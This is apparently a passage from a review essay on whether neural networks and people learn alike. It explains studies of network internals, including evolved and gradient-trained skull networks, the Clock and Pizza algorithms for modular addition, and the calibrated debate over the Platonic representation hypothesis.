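| Errors on new tasks | Models give the same wrong answers as people more often than an unrelated learner of equal skill does | No more overlap than with the unrelated learner | No extra overlap, despite equal skill | Extra overlap in models that never saw human text |
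| Response to interventions | Changing an internal value changes the answer as it would in the human method | The changes fit some other method | Researchers trace a different method through to the answer | The human method predicts the effects of many separate changes |
| Similarity as skill rises | Models become more like people inside as they approach human skill | Similarity levels off or falls | Better models are less similar, on a measure chosen in advance | Similarity keeps rising when the amount of human text stays fixed |
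| Order of learning | Models acquire abilities in the order children do, with the same temporary mistakes | The order depends on the model's own data and design | Different orders after similar experience | The same order where word frequency cannot explain it |
| What cannot be learned | People and models struggle with the same artificial rules | Models easily learn rules that people cannot, or the reverse | Large, stable differences in what is learnable | The same limits in learners with different designs |

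Comparing models' similarity to people as their skill rises works only up to human level, at least for errors, because a model that gets everything right has no errors to share with people. Showing internal similarity takes more than a good prediction score. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) also requires a match in the relations between encoded items, evidence for a specific mechanism, severe controls and replication before accepting that an LLM reproduces the brain's language system. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) calls for stronger criteria to separate genuine mechanisms from surface fit, and warns that neuroscientists could otherwise replace one black box with another.

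The order and limits of learning are better evidence about inductive bias than about the steps a finished system uses. They also depend on how much training each learner gets, since a model that fails to learn a rule after a million examples might learn it after a billion. Interventions give the most direct evidence about steps, but only for the model. Researchers can change a single number inside an LLM and run it again, but they can't do the same to the digit a pupil carries while adding. They have to infer people's methods from timing, errors and spoken working, as in the older tests of strong equivalence. An intervention on an LLM can therefore be only as decisive as the account of human thinking it is compared with.

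## Experiments that keep the task and change the learner

When two small artificial networks do the same task and differ only in how they learned, researchers can compare their internals to see how much the learning process matters. These comparisons test the difference view's premise that the mechanism a learner finds depends on how it learns. They are weaker evidence about people, who differ from both networks.

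### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more of 15 images as parents, and the site mutated the networks that drew them to make the next generation. Visitors had no set target, and they often changed direction when something interesting turned up.

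Each picture has its own small network, which takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture, so the picture is a complete record of what the network does. Researchers can also draw the activity of each internal unit as an image, with one value per pixel.

To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to give the right colour for every pixel. The two skulls look the same. The pixels are the only inputs, and the two networks give the same colour for practically all of them.

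The networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the two sides match only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Kumar and colleagues call the gradient-trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores the same information in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces also affect unrelated features.

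A simpler picture shows how this can happen without affecting the output. Suppose the brightness of a pixel should equal its horizontal distance from the middle, so that it is 0.5 both at $x = 0.5$ and at $x = -0.5$. One network could compute $w|x|$, with a single weight for both sides. Another could compute $w_1\max(0, x) + w_2\max(0, -x)$, with a weight for each side. If all the weights are 1, the two networks draw the same picture. Raising $w$ to 1.2 brightens both sides equally, but raising $w_1$ to 1.2 brightens only the right side.

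Kumar and colleagues did much the same with the skull networks, varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples they published, but they also released the full set.

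The researchers also tested whether the second network does encode the skull's features but spreads each one over many units. They looked for regular patterns in combinations of units and shifted many weights at once in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in sensible ways, and the other still fell apart. Two systems can therefore behave identically and still differ inside, in a way that affects what they could easily learn next.

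The experiment is narrow because Kumar and colleagues examined only three pictures in detail, each drawn by a separate network. Drawing one picture is an easy task, and according to the contravariance principle, easier tasks have more solutions. A network that had to draw trillions of different skulls might work best by encoding symmetry once and reusing it. Kumar and colleagues consider this possible but did not test it.

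Kumar and colleagues do argue that LLMs show signs of the same problem. When asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 answered 9 in all three attempts. When asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They take this as clear evidence that the model used different algorithms for stationery and animals. The evidence is weaker than that, because a single adding routine could also fail if it received a poorer encoding of the numbers in the second question. GPT-4 got both right, but that doesn't show whether it has one adding routine or just enough separate ones to cover the common cases.

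### Gradient descent or its objective

The comparison doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause of the second network's disorderly internals, because the two networks differed in more than the update rule. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, whereas the second network had its full size from the start. The evolved network's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps of the search, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited that symmetry. Picbreeder's visitors saw only the pictures, but they may have favoured symmetrical ones because people find symmetry attractive, so human taste may have shaped the internals indirectly.

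An older experiment by Woolley and Stanley, which Kumar and colleagues cite, separates two of these factors. It used the same evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder but replaced the visitors' choices with a fixed target picture. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target leads to untidy internal structure even without gradient descent, although a large network is not necessarily fractured.

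The opposite experiment is to keep gradient descent and change the objective. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, did this with a second network called a unified factored organizer, or UFO. The organizer tries to squeeze the main network's activity through a narrow bottleneck, often only two numbers wide, and then reconstruct it. Regular activity survives this better than irregular activity, just as "ten black tiles, then ten white" is a shorter description than a list of 20 random colours. The main network learns to minimise

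$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}}$

where $\lambda$ sets how much regularity counts. The main network can't lower the second term just by making its activity weaker, because the researchers rescale the activity first. They also train the organizer only on the activity it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular activity and stop penalising it.

Sheppard and colleagues used this method to train networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly. Ordinary gradient descent again produced irregular internals. With the organizer, the best networks had many more symmetric units but drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the researchers found their settings by trial and error. Even on this easy task, the successful networks differed inside. One version of the method produced many near-copies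 of the same regular patterns, and another produced units that mostly traced the butterfly's main shape.

| | Fixed target picture only | A different or additional objective |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | More units and connections than the originals | Regular internals, when visitors chose what they liked |
| Gradient descent | Irregular internals | More regular internals in successful runs, when training also rewarded regularity |

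The table combines separate experiments, and the two objectives in its last column are quite different. But in both rows, the internals changed when the objective changed and the update rule stayed the same. This counts against the argument that LLMs must think differently because brains don't use gradient descent, but not against the broader difference view, since the objective is also part of the learning process.

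Regular internal structure also seems to help a network learn. Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers count as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. It typically memorises these within about 1,000 steps but gets almost none of the others right for tens of thousands more. Then its accuracy on the unseen problems rises quickly to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

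With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the median network needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen problems. Adding the best version of the organizer cut this to 8,000 steps, about a twelfth as many. Other versions cut the number by a factor of 2 to 7.5. The saving in computing power is proportionally smaller, because each step also trains the organizer.

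In one control experiment, an organizer with fixed random weights, which could not have learned anything about regularity, still cut the number of steps by up to a factor of three in some set-ups. But in another set-up, it prevented seven of eight networks from grokking within the allotted steps. So part of the benefit probably comes from forcing the activity into fewer dimensions rather than from a learned model of regular activity.

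### Adding on a clock face

Arithmetic with remainders is useful here because researchers can work out the algorithm a trained network uses to do it, which they usually can't do for tasks involving pictures or sentences. The best-studied case is modular addition, which people use to add hours to a clock time. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because 10 + 3 is 13 and a clock starts again after 12.

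Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 numbers. Many of the networks encoded the numbers as points on a circle, but they appeared to use two different algorithms to add them. Both algorithms are easier to follow on a clock with 12 numbers. Each number has two coordinates, its height above the centre and its distance to the right, so 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1).

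The Clock algorithm adds the angles. Measured clockwise from 12, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, and 30° is the position of 1. A network has only the coordinates, so it has to use the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$

$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$

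The height of the answer is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and its distance to the right is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Those are the coordinates of 1 on the clock face. This method requires multiplying one input's coordinates by the other's.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at about (0.25, 0.07), a quarter of the way out from the centre, in the direction halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoint of 12 and 1 lies in the same direction but further out. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add to 1, lies on the same line on the other side of the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The network can find the right slice using addition and absolute values, without multiplying the two inputs.

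The Pizza algorithm, unlike the Clock algorithm, has trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the clock. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. A clock with 59 numbers has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still have midpoints close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 91% with three circles.

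The researchers used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. The score for the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. For one trained network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores on each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Whether a network used Clock or Pizza depended on its architecture. Ordinary Transformer attention can multiply one input by another, while attention fixed at a constant value can only add them. Zhong and colleagues added a dial that ran from ordinary to constant attention. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to be Clocks and those with mostly constant attention tended to be Pizzas, and the switch between them was fairly sharp. In wider networks, it came at a higher setting of the dial. The task and the training procedure stayed the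 same, so this looks like good evidence for the difference view, even on a simple problem.

Many networks fitted neither description. By the paper's strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer Transformers encoded the numbers on circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

### One algorithm after all?

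Two later papers dispute the conclusion that these networks use different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks without attention all use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10.

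A network can do something similar with its circles, each of which narrows down the answer without identifying it clearly. In the earlier example of 10 + 3 on the 12-number clock, the first circle is an ordinary clock face, where each number is one place further round than the last. On a second circle, each number is five places further round. Each circle scores every candidate answer by the cosine of that answer's angle from the correct position.

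| Candidate answer | Score on the first circle | Score on the second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

On the first circle alone, the wrong answer 2 scores nearly as well as the correct answer, 1. On the second, 6 does. Only the correct answer scores highly on both, and when the network adds the scores, no wrong answer has a total score above 1. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed to keep the correct answer comfortably ahead grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. Their trained networks followed this pattern across a wide range of clock sizes.

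They also tested the account by replacing the activity of the networks' units with simple waves fitted to it. Across many architectures and training settings, the networks still got every answer right. But the learner affected how many circles a network used. One-layer networks that received each number as a separate on-off input used every possible circle. Adding another layer, or letting the network learn its own encoding of the numbers, reduced the number of circles to a handful.

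McCracken and colleagues think earlier researchers disagreed because they compared networks at different levels of abstraction. Zhong and colleagues described how a network handles one circle, while McCracken and colleagues describe how the whole network combines its circles. They compare their abstract algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with either a linked list or a queue. In an appendix, they place the shared solution at Marr's computational level, which covers what a system computes and why. If they are right, the result gives less support to the convergence view, which requires the steps to match. But combining evidence from several circles sounds like a coarse description of steps.

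Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the supposed Clock networks are not Clocks. They took networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published, gathered all the first-layer units that worked on the same circle, and plotted their joint activity for every pair of inputs. If the Clock account were right, attention would already have added the angles by this stage, so all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point and the plot would be a ring. The plot was instead a filled disc, nearly identical to the Pizza network's. Adding the two points on the circle, as the Pizza algorithm does, produces such a disc.

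This is a direct disagreement about what happens inside the Clock networks, and a coarser description wouldn't remove it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock mechanism is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They also found a case where architecture does change the geometry. When they fed a network the two encoded numbers side by side, instead of adding them or passing them through attention, the plot was a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus keeps the position of each input separate instead of keeping only their sum, as the disc does.

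| What researchers compared | Ordinary and constant attention | Inputs added and inputs side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for the scores on one circle (Zhong and colleagues) | Different | Not compared |
| Joint activity of first-layer units (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) | Same | Different |
| Strategy of the whole network (McCracken and colleagues) | Same | Same |

The same pair of networks can count as alike or different depending on the level of description, as column multiplication and halving-and-doubling did. One way to choose a level is to ask which differences affect how the networks behave when someone alters them. After Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the Pizza network failed completely on pairs a certain distance apart, while the accuracy of the network they called a Clock didn't depend on distance. Someone who described the two networks as the same couldn't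 predict that result, but could still predict that both would perform better with more circles.

Neuron pursuit, a different way of training, also produces weights that follow sine waves on modular addition. It builds up a network by repeatedly adding a few neurons with carefully chosen weights and then reducing the error of the enlarged network. The waves are therefore less likely to be an accident of training a full-sized network all at once. They suit the task because the numbers on a clock repeat, as waves do. But all these learners are artificial networks fitted to the same answers. No one has shown that people do anything like combining several circles when they add hours on a clock, and many probably just count forward from the starting hour.

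### Traces of the learning rule

A learning rule may leave signs in a network even if it doesn't change the final algorithm. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) tested whether summary statistics of a network are enough to identify the rule that trained it. They trained many networks with different architectures and tasks, using four learning rules. Two were common forms of gradient descent, which needs to send errors back through exact copies of the forward connections. The other two avoid this biologically implausible requirement.

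During training, Nayebi and colleagues recorded statistics of the weights, the activity of the units and the changes in that activity, then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics. The classifiers could distinguish the rules, even on architectures absent from their training data. Activity statistics were more reliable than weight statistics when the measurements were noisy or covered only some of the units. The researchers suggested that recordings from several hundred neurons, taken repeatedly as an animal learns, might be enough to identify the brain's learning rule.

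This supports the premise that the update rule affects a network's internals, but the effect may be irrelevant to cognition. The classifiers relied on the course of learning and on broad statistics, such as how activity varied across units, and neither shows which algorithm a finished network uses. Similarly, a teacher could tell from two pupils' exercise books which one had learned by drill and which by worked examples, even if both now multiply in columns. The result is more useful for finding out how brains learn than for deciding whether two learners think alike. Comparisons of learning rules with brain scans address how brains learn.

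### Orbits and hidden parts

LLMs predict sequences, a task very different from drawing skulls or adding hours. Researchers can study a task closer to this by generating sequences from a process they fully understand, training a model on them, and checking whether the model has recovered that process.

Vafa and colleagues (2025) did this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a Transformer on many simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next, and it learned to do this well. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics can make the same predictions from the law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To find out whether the model had learned anything equivalent, they trained it further on examples of the forces, then used a program to search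 for the formula that best described its force predictions.

The formula was not Newton's, and it changed when Vafa and colleagues used a different sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model relied on task-specific rules of thumb instead of a general law. This is evidence against the idea that good prediction by itself leads a learner to the mechanism behind the data.

This result is weaker evidence that the model is unlike people. Decades before Newton explained planetary orbits, Johannes Kepler predicted them accurately using ellipses, without a law of universal gravitation. A model that continues an orbit from its shape would be closer to Kepler than to Newton, though the experiment doesn't show that this model worked that way. The test also measures what a model learns easily from further training, so it could miss some trace of the law that this training didn't draw on.

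*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), by Shai and colleagues, reports a case where training did recover the structure behind the data. The researchers generated sequences from several hidden processes running in parallel, whose states jointly determined each token. To predict the next token, a model must track how likely each hidden state is. It could track a probability for every combination of states across the processes, or track each process separately.

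The second way needs far fewer numbers. Five processes with three states each have 3^5 = 243 combinations, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the model needs 242 numbers to track them all. Tracking each process separately takes two numbers per process, or ten in total. If the processes are independent, those ten numbers hold the same information as the 242. The trained Transformers used this second way, encoding each process in its own set of directions in their internal activity. Early in training, they tended to use it even when the processes were not fully independent and separating them made the predictions less accurate. This looks like an inductive bias towards splitting the world into parts.

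Differences between the tasks may explain why ordinary gradient descent produced tidy, separate parts here, without an organizer or any breeding, but a disorderly skull and no single law for the orbits. A model can't predict Shai and colleagues' sequences well without tracking the hidden processes, whereas a network can draw one skull without encoding its symmetry and a model can continue many orbits without calculating a force. A fairer test of whether a Transformer can learn Newton's law would be a task that is hard to do without it, such as predicting how all the orbits change when a new planet of a given mass arrives. If the model still ended up with a different formula for each sample of solar systems, an overly easy task could no longer explain its failure.

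## Whether separately trained networks come to share representations

Researchers have worked out the algorithm that some small networks use to add on a clock face. They usually can't do this for large networks, but they can compare how two large networks encode the same inputs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on one shared representation as they become more capable. They think this representation is a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. On this view, a photo of a dog and a sentence about it are two shadows of the same dog, and a good enough learner could infer what the dog is like from either.

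If the hypothesis is right, differences in data, objective and architecture matter less as learners improve. This would support the convergence view, but only for representations, since the hypothesis does not cover the steps that networks apply to them.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The first is the contravariance principle: the more tasks a representation must serve, the fewer representations will work. The second is that larger networks can compute more functions, so two large networks are more likely to both reach the best solution, while two small ones may reach different compromises. The third is that networks tend toward simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think larger networks do so more strongly. The argument about size works only if there is a single best solution. If several are equally good, larger networks could still end up with different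 ones.

They also work out what the shared representation would be in an idealised world, where photos and text each record every event without losing anything. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. The best such network gives each pair a similarity equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \ln \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$

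Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5%, and both together in 4%. If dogs and leads were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.5% of scenes, so their PMI is ln 8, or about 2.08. A network trained on photos and a network trained on text would arrive at the same number, because it depends only on how often dogs and leads appear, separately and together. But real photos and text lose information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a sentence can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a photo can't easily convey a belief in free speech.

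### Two ways to score similarity

Researchers compare how two networks arrange the same $n$ items. They can't compare the networks' vectors number by number, because the vectors may have different widths and the networks' units have no common order.

One score is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each item $i$, researchers find the $k$ items with the closest vectors in network A, written $N_A(i)$, and do the same in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

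$\text{overlap} = \dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \dfrac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of items, near or far. Researchers first subtract the network's average vector from each item's vector. They then multiply the vectors for items $i$ and $j$ number by number and add up the products, which gives a table of similarities $K$ for network A and another, $L$, for network B. CKA measures how well the two tables match:

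$\text{CKA} = \dfrac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, but they can disagree sharply. Suppose two networks each place six words along a line.

| | dog | wolf | car | lorry | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Position in network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

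Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for $k = 1$ is 1. CKA is only 0.25, because A puts the vehicles in the middle and B puts the fruit there.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by how much they agreed on the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photos. Models that did well on more of 19 visual tasks had more similar representations. However, 49 of the 78 had the same architecture and objective and differed only in their training images, so the comparison mostly tested the effect of data.

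Their more striking test compared vision models with language models. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then recorded, for each pair of models, the highest overlap between any layer of one and any layer of the other. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models. More detailed captions also raised the overlap, which fits the idea that missing information limits agreement. But the overlap still depended on how the vision models were trained. CLIP models, which learn from photos together with text, overlapped more with language models than other vision models did, and their overlap fell after further training to classify photos.

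The highest overlap was about 0.16, so on average the two models shared 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap from complete overlap is noise or a real difference between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used neighbour overlap because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same type. The paper argues that a similarity measure may not need to capture exactly how alike unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but choosing the measure after another had given disappointing results makes the test less severe.

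Huh and colleagues also cite stitching experiments, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another to test whether the second can use the first's representation. In one study, a single linear map from a vision model into an LLM was enough for the LLM to describe images and answer questions about them. In another, an encoder trained in one language worked with a decoder trained in a different one without any learned map. Successful stitching is good evidence that the networks' representations are compatible, especially with no learned map, because a learned map could itself make up for some of the differences between them.

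### Why unrelated networks can look similar

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no underlying similarity. One cause is width, the number of values in each vector.

To see how width affects CKA, suppose two networks give each of $n$ items a random vector of width $d$, and the two sets of vectors are unrelated. An entry on the diagonal of a similarity table compares an item with itself and is about $d$. Any other entry compares two different items, so it is positive or negative at random, with a typical size of $\sqrt{d}$. In the numerator of CKA, the products of these other entries mostly cancel out. The diagonal products are all positive and add up to about $nd^2$. The denominator contains squares, which can't cancel, so the other entries add about $n^2 d$ to the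 same $nd^2$. The expected score is therefore roughly

$\dfrac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2 d} = \dfrac{d}{n+d}$

Every item resembles itself in any network, and in wide networks this trivial agreement dominates the score. Width makes no difference to neighbour overlap, because each of an item's $k$ neighbours in one network has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of also being its neighbour in the other. The table uses 1,024 items, as Huh and colleagues did.

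| Width of both networks | Expected CKA for unrelated data | Expected overlap of ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

These figures agree with proofs by Gröger and colleagues. The researchers calculate CKA from covariances, which gives the same score, and prove that the numerator then averages $d^2/(n-1)$ for unrelated data, or about 16,400 at width 4,096. For normally distributed data, the denominator averages $d(n+d)/(n-1)$, or about 20,500, so the ratio of the two averages is again 0.80. They also prove the formula for neighbour overlap, which gives 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

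Width also inflates CKA for networks that are similar. If two representations share half their variance, their true CKA is 0.25, but the measured score approaches 1 as the networks get wider and the number of items stays fixed.

Depth adds a separate problem when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers. Two networks with ten layers each have 100 possible pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. If the scores were independent and normally distributed around the chance level, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above it, and the best of 1,600 about 3.4. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but deeper networks still have more pairs that could score high by chance. They also tend to be wider, so both problems raise their scores.

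### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that images no longer go with their own captions. They then repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this at least 200 times. The threshold $\tau$ is the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. They turn the real score $s$ into a calibrated one:

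$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$

For example, a CKA of 0.85 looks impressive, but if shuffled captions often reach 0.80, the calibrated score is only 0.25.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions from the Wikipedia dataset that Huh and colleagues used. The table shows the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models.

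| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (how well one arrangement can be rotated onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbour overlap barely changed, while the trends in scores that use all pairs of items shrank by about half or more. The distances between close neighbours also didn't converge across models. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items, they found no similarity beyond chance for most pairs of models. They therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near which but not on the distances. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with models trained on video.

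All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both types of score, so the overall arrangements do have something in common. The evidence that overall similarity *grows* as models improve largely disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remained. The pairs involved only 12 language models, from three families released in 2022 and 2023.

Gröger and colleagues present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, because networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), from EPFL, the Swiss institute where much of the work took place, reports that Huh's group responded constructively when Gröger's team contacted them before publication.

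### Larger test sets

An item's ten nearest neighbours are a smaller fraction of a larger test set. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap between vision and language models' neighbours collapses on larger sets unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion, and concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

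The ten nearest neighbours of an image are the closest 1% in a set of 1,024 images, but the closest 0.001% in a set of a million. For a photo of a terrier, the ten in the smaller set might be other dogs, while the ten in the larger set might all be terriers lying on a sofa. A language model given the caption "my terrier" cannot pick out those sofa photos. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse in overlap to this change of scale, and found that overlap stays nearly stable when the neighbours remain a fixed share of the test set.

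The two interpretations differ less than they seem to, because in both, the models agree much better about the nearest 1% than about the nearest 0.001%. Whether someone calls that convergence depends on how detailed they require the agreement to be.

### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap compares nearby items and depends only on which ones are related. CKA compares all items and also depends on the distances between them. Either difference could therefore explain why the trend disappears in CKA.

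To separate them, You and colleagues needed a score that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. A tree for $n$ items has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of those links that two networks' trees have in common. In the six-word example, both trees link dog to wolf, car to lorry and apple to pear. Network A then links wolf to car and lorry to apple, while B links wolf to apple and pear to car. The trees share three of their five links, so the score is 0.6.

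You and colleagues also made stricter versions of the neighbour and tree scores, which reduce the credit for a shared link if its length differs between the networks. They first put both networks on a common scale, then multiply the credit by

$\exp\left(-\dfrac{|\ln D_A - \ln D_B|}{\tau}\right)$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two lengths and $\tau$, unrelated to the calibration threshold, sets the tolerance. If a link is twice as long in one network, it earns half credit when $\tau$ is 1. When $\tau$ is 0.01, a difference of just 1% reduces the credit to 0.37.

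| | Which items are linked | Also requires similar distances |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Similarity generally grows with ability | Similarity falls and the trend flattens as the requirement gets stricter |
| Spanning tree | Similarity generally grows with ability | Similarity falls and the trend flattens as the requirement gets stricter |

You et al. conclude from calibrated results that networks converge on relations, both local and global, but much less on distances.

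Shi and colleagues question how much the tree adds to a comparison of nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so two networks with the same nearest neighbours automatically share much of their trees. All three shared links in the six-word example arise this way, as did about 88% of the shared links in the pairs of models they studied. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance predicts, but the study did not establish that better models share more of them. The claim that the overall structure converges therefore rests on a small part of the score.

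### Whether global convergence remains open

The studies seem to contradict each other partly because they test for different degrees of agreement. Shi and colleagues arrange the criteria by strength.

| What two networks must agree on | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances | What Huh and colleagues' idealised learners share |
| All distances, apart from overall scale | A perfect CKA score |
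| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | Implied by a perfect CKA score |
| Links in the spanning tree | You and colleagues' test |
| Nearest neighbours | Huh and colleagues' main evidence |

If two networks put all distances in the same order, they must also agree on trees and neighbours, but they can agree on either of these without agreeing on the other. The Platonic hypothesis claims a kind of agreement near the top of the table, but most of the evidence for it is of the kinds at the bottom.

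Shi and colleagues also argue that calibration can hide real convergence. Chance CKA depends less on a layer's width than on its effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions along which its activity varies. For two layers with the same effective dimension, the expected chance score is that dimension divided by $n-1$. The random data in the earlier example have an effective dimension of about 819 at width 4,096, which again gives 0.80. If a layer that wide varied along only 50 directions, the chance score would be about 0.05. So 0.80 is close to a worst case for real networks.

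The layer with the highest chance score may not be the one that matches best, and this can distort a trend. Suppose a small model's best match scores 0.30 and its threshold is 0.10, so its calibrated score is 0.22. A larger model's best match scores 0.35, but another of its layers has a high effective dimension, which raises the threshold to 0.20. Its calibrated score is 0.19, lower than the small model's even though its best match is higher. In the LLaMA-1 family, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

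One of Gröger and colleagues' results is hard to explain this way. When they used a version of CKA corrected to average zero for unrelated data at any width, the correlation between similarity and ability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. But by Shi and colleagues' own formula, chance scores on this version typically differ from zero by only about 0.001 with 1,024 items, so calibration should hardly change the scores. Either something else in the procedure removed the trend, or the original similarities were so small that tiny corrections mattered. Until someone resolves this, neither side has a convincing case about the overall arrangement.

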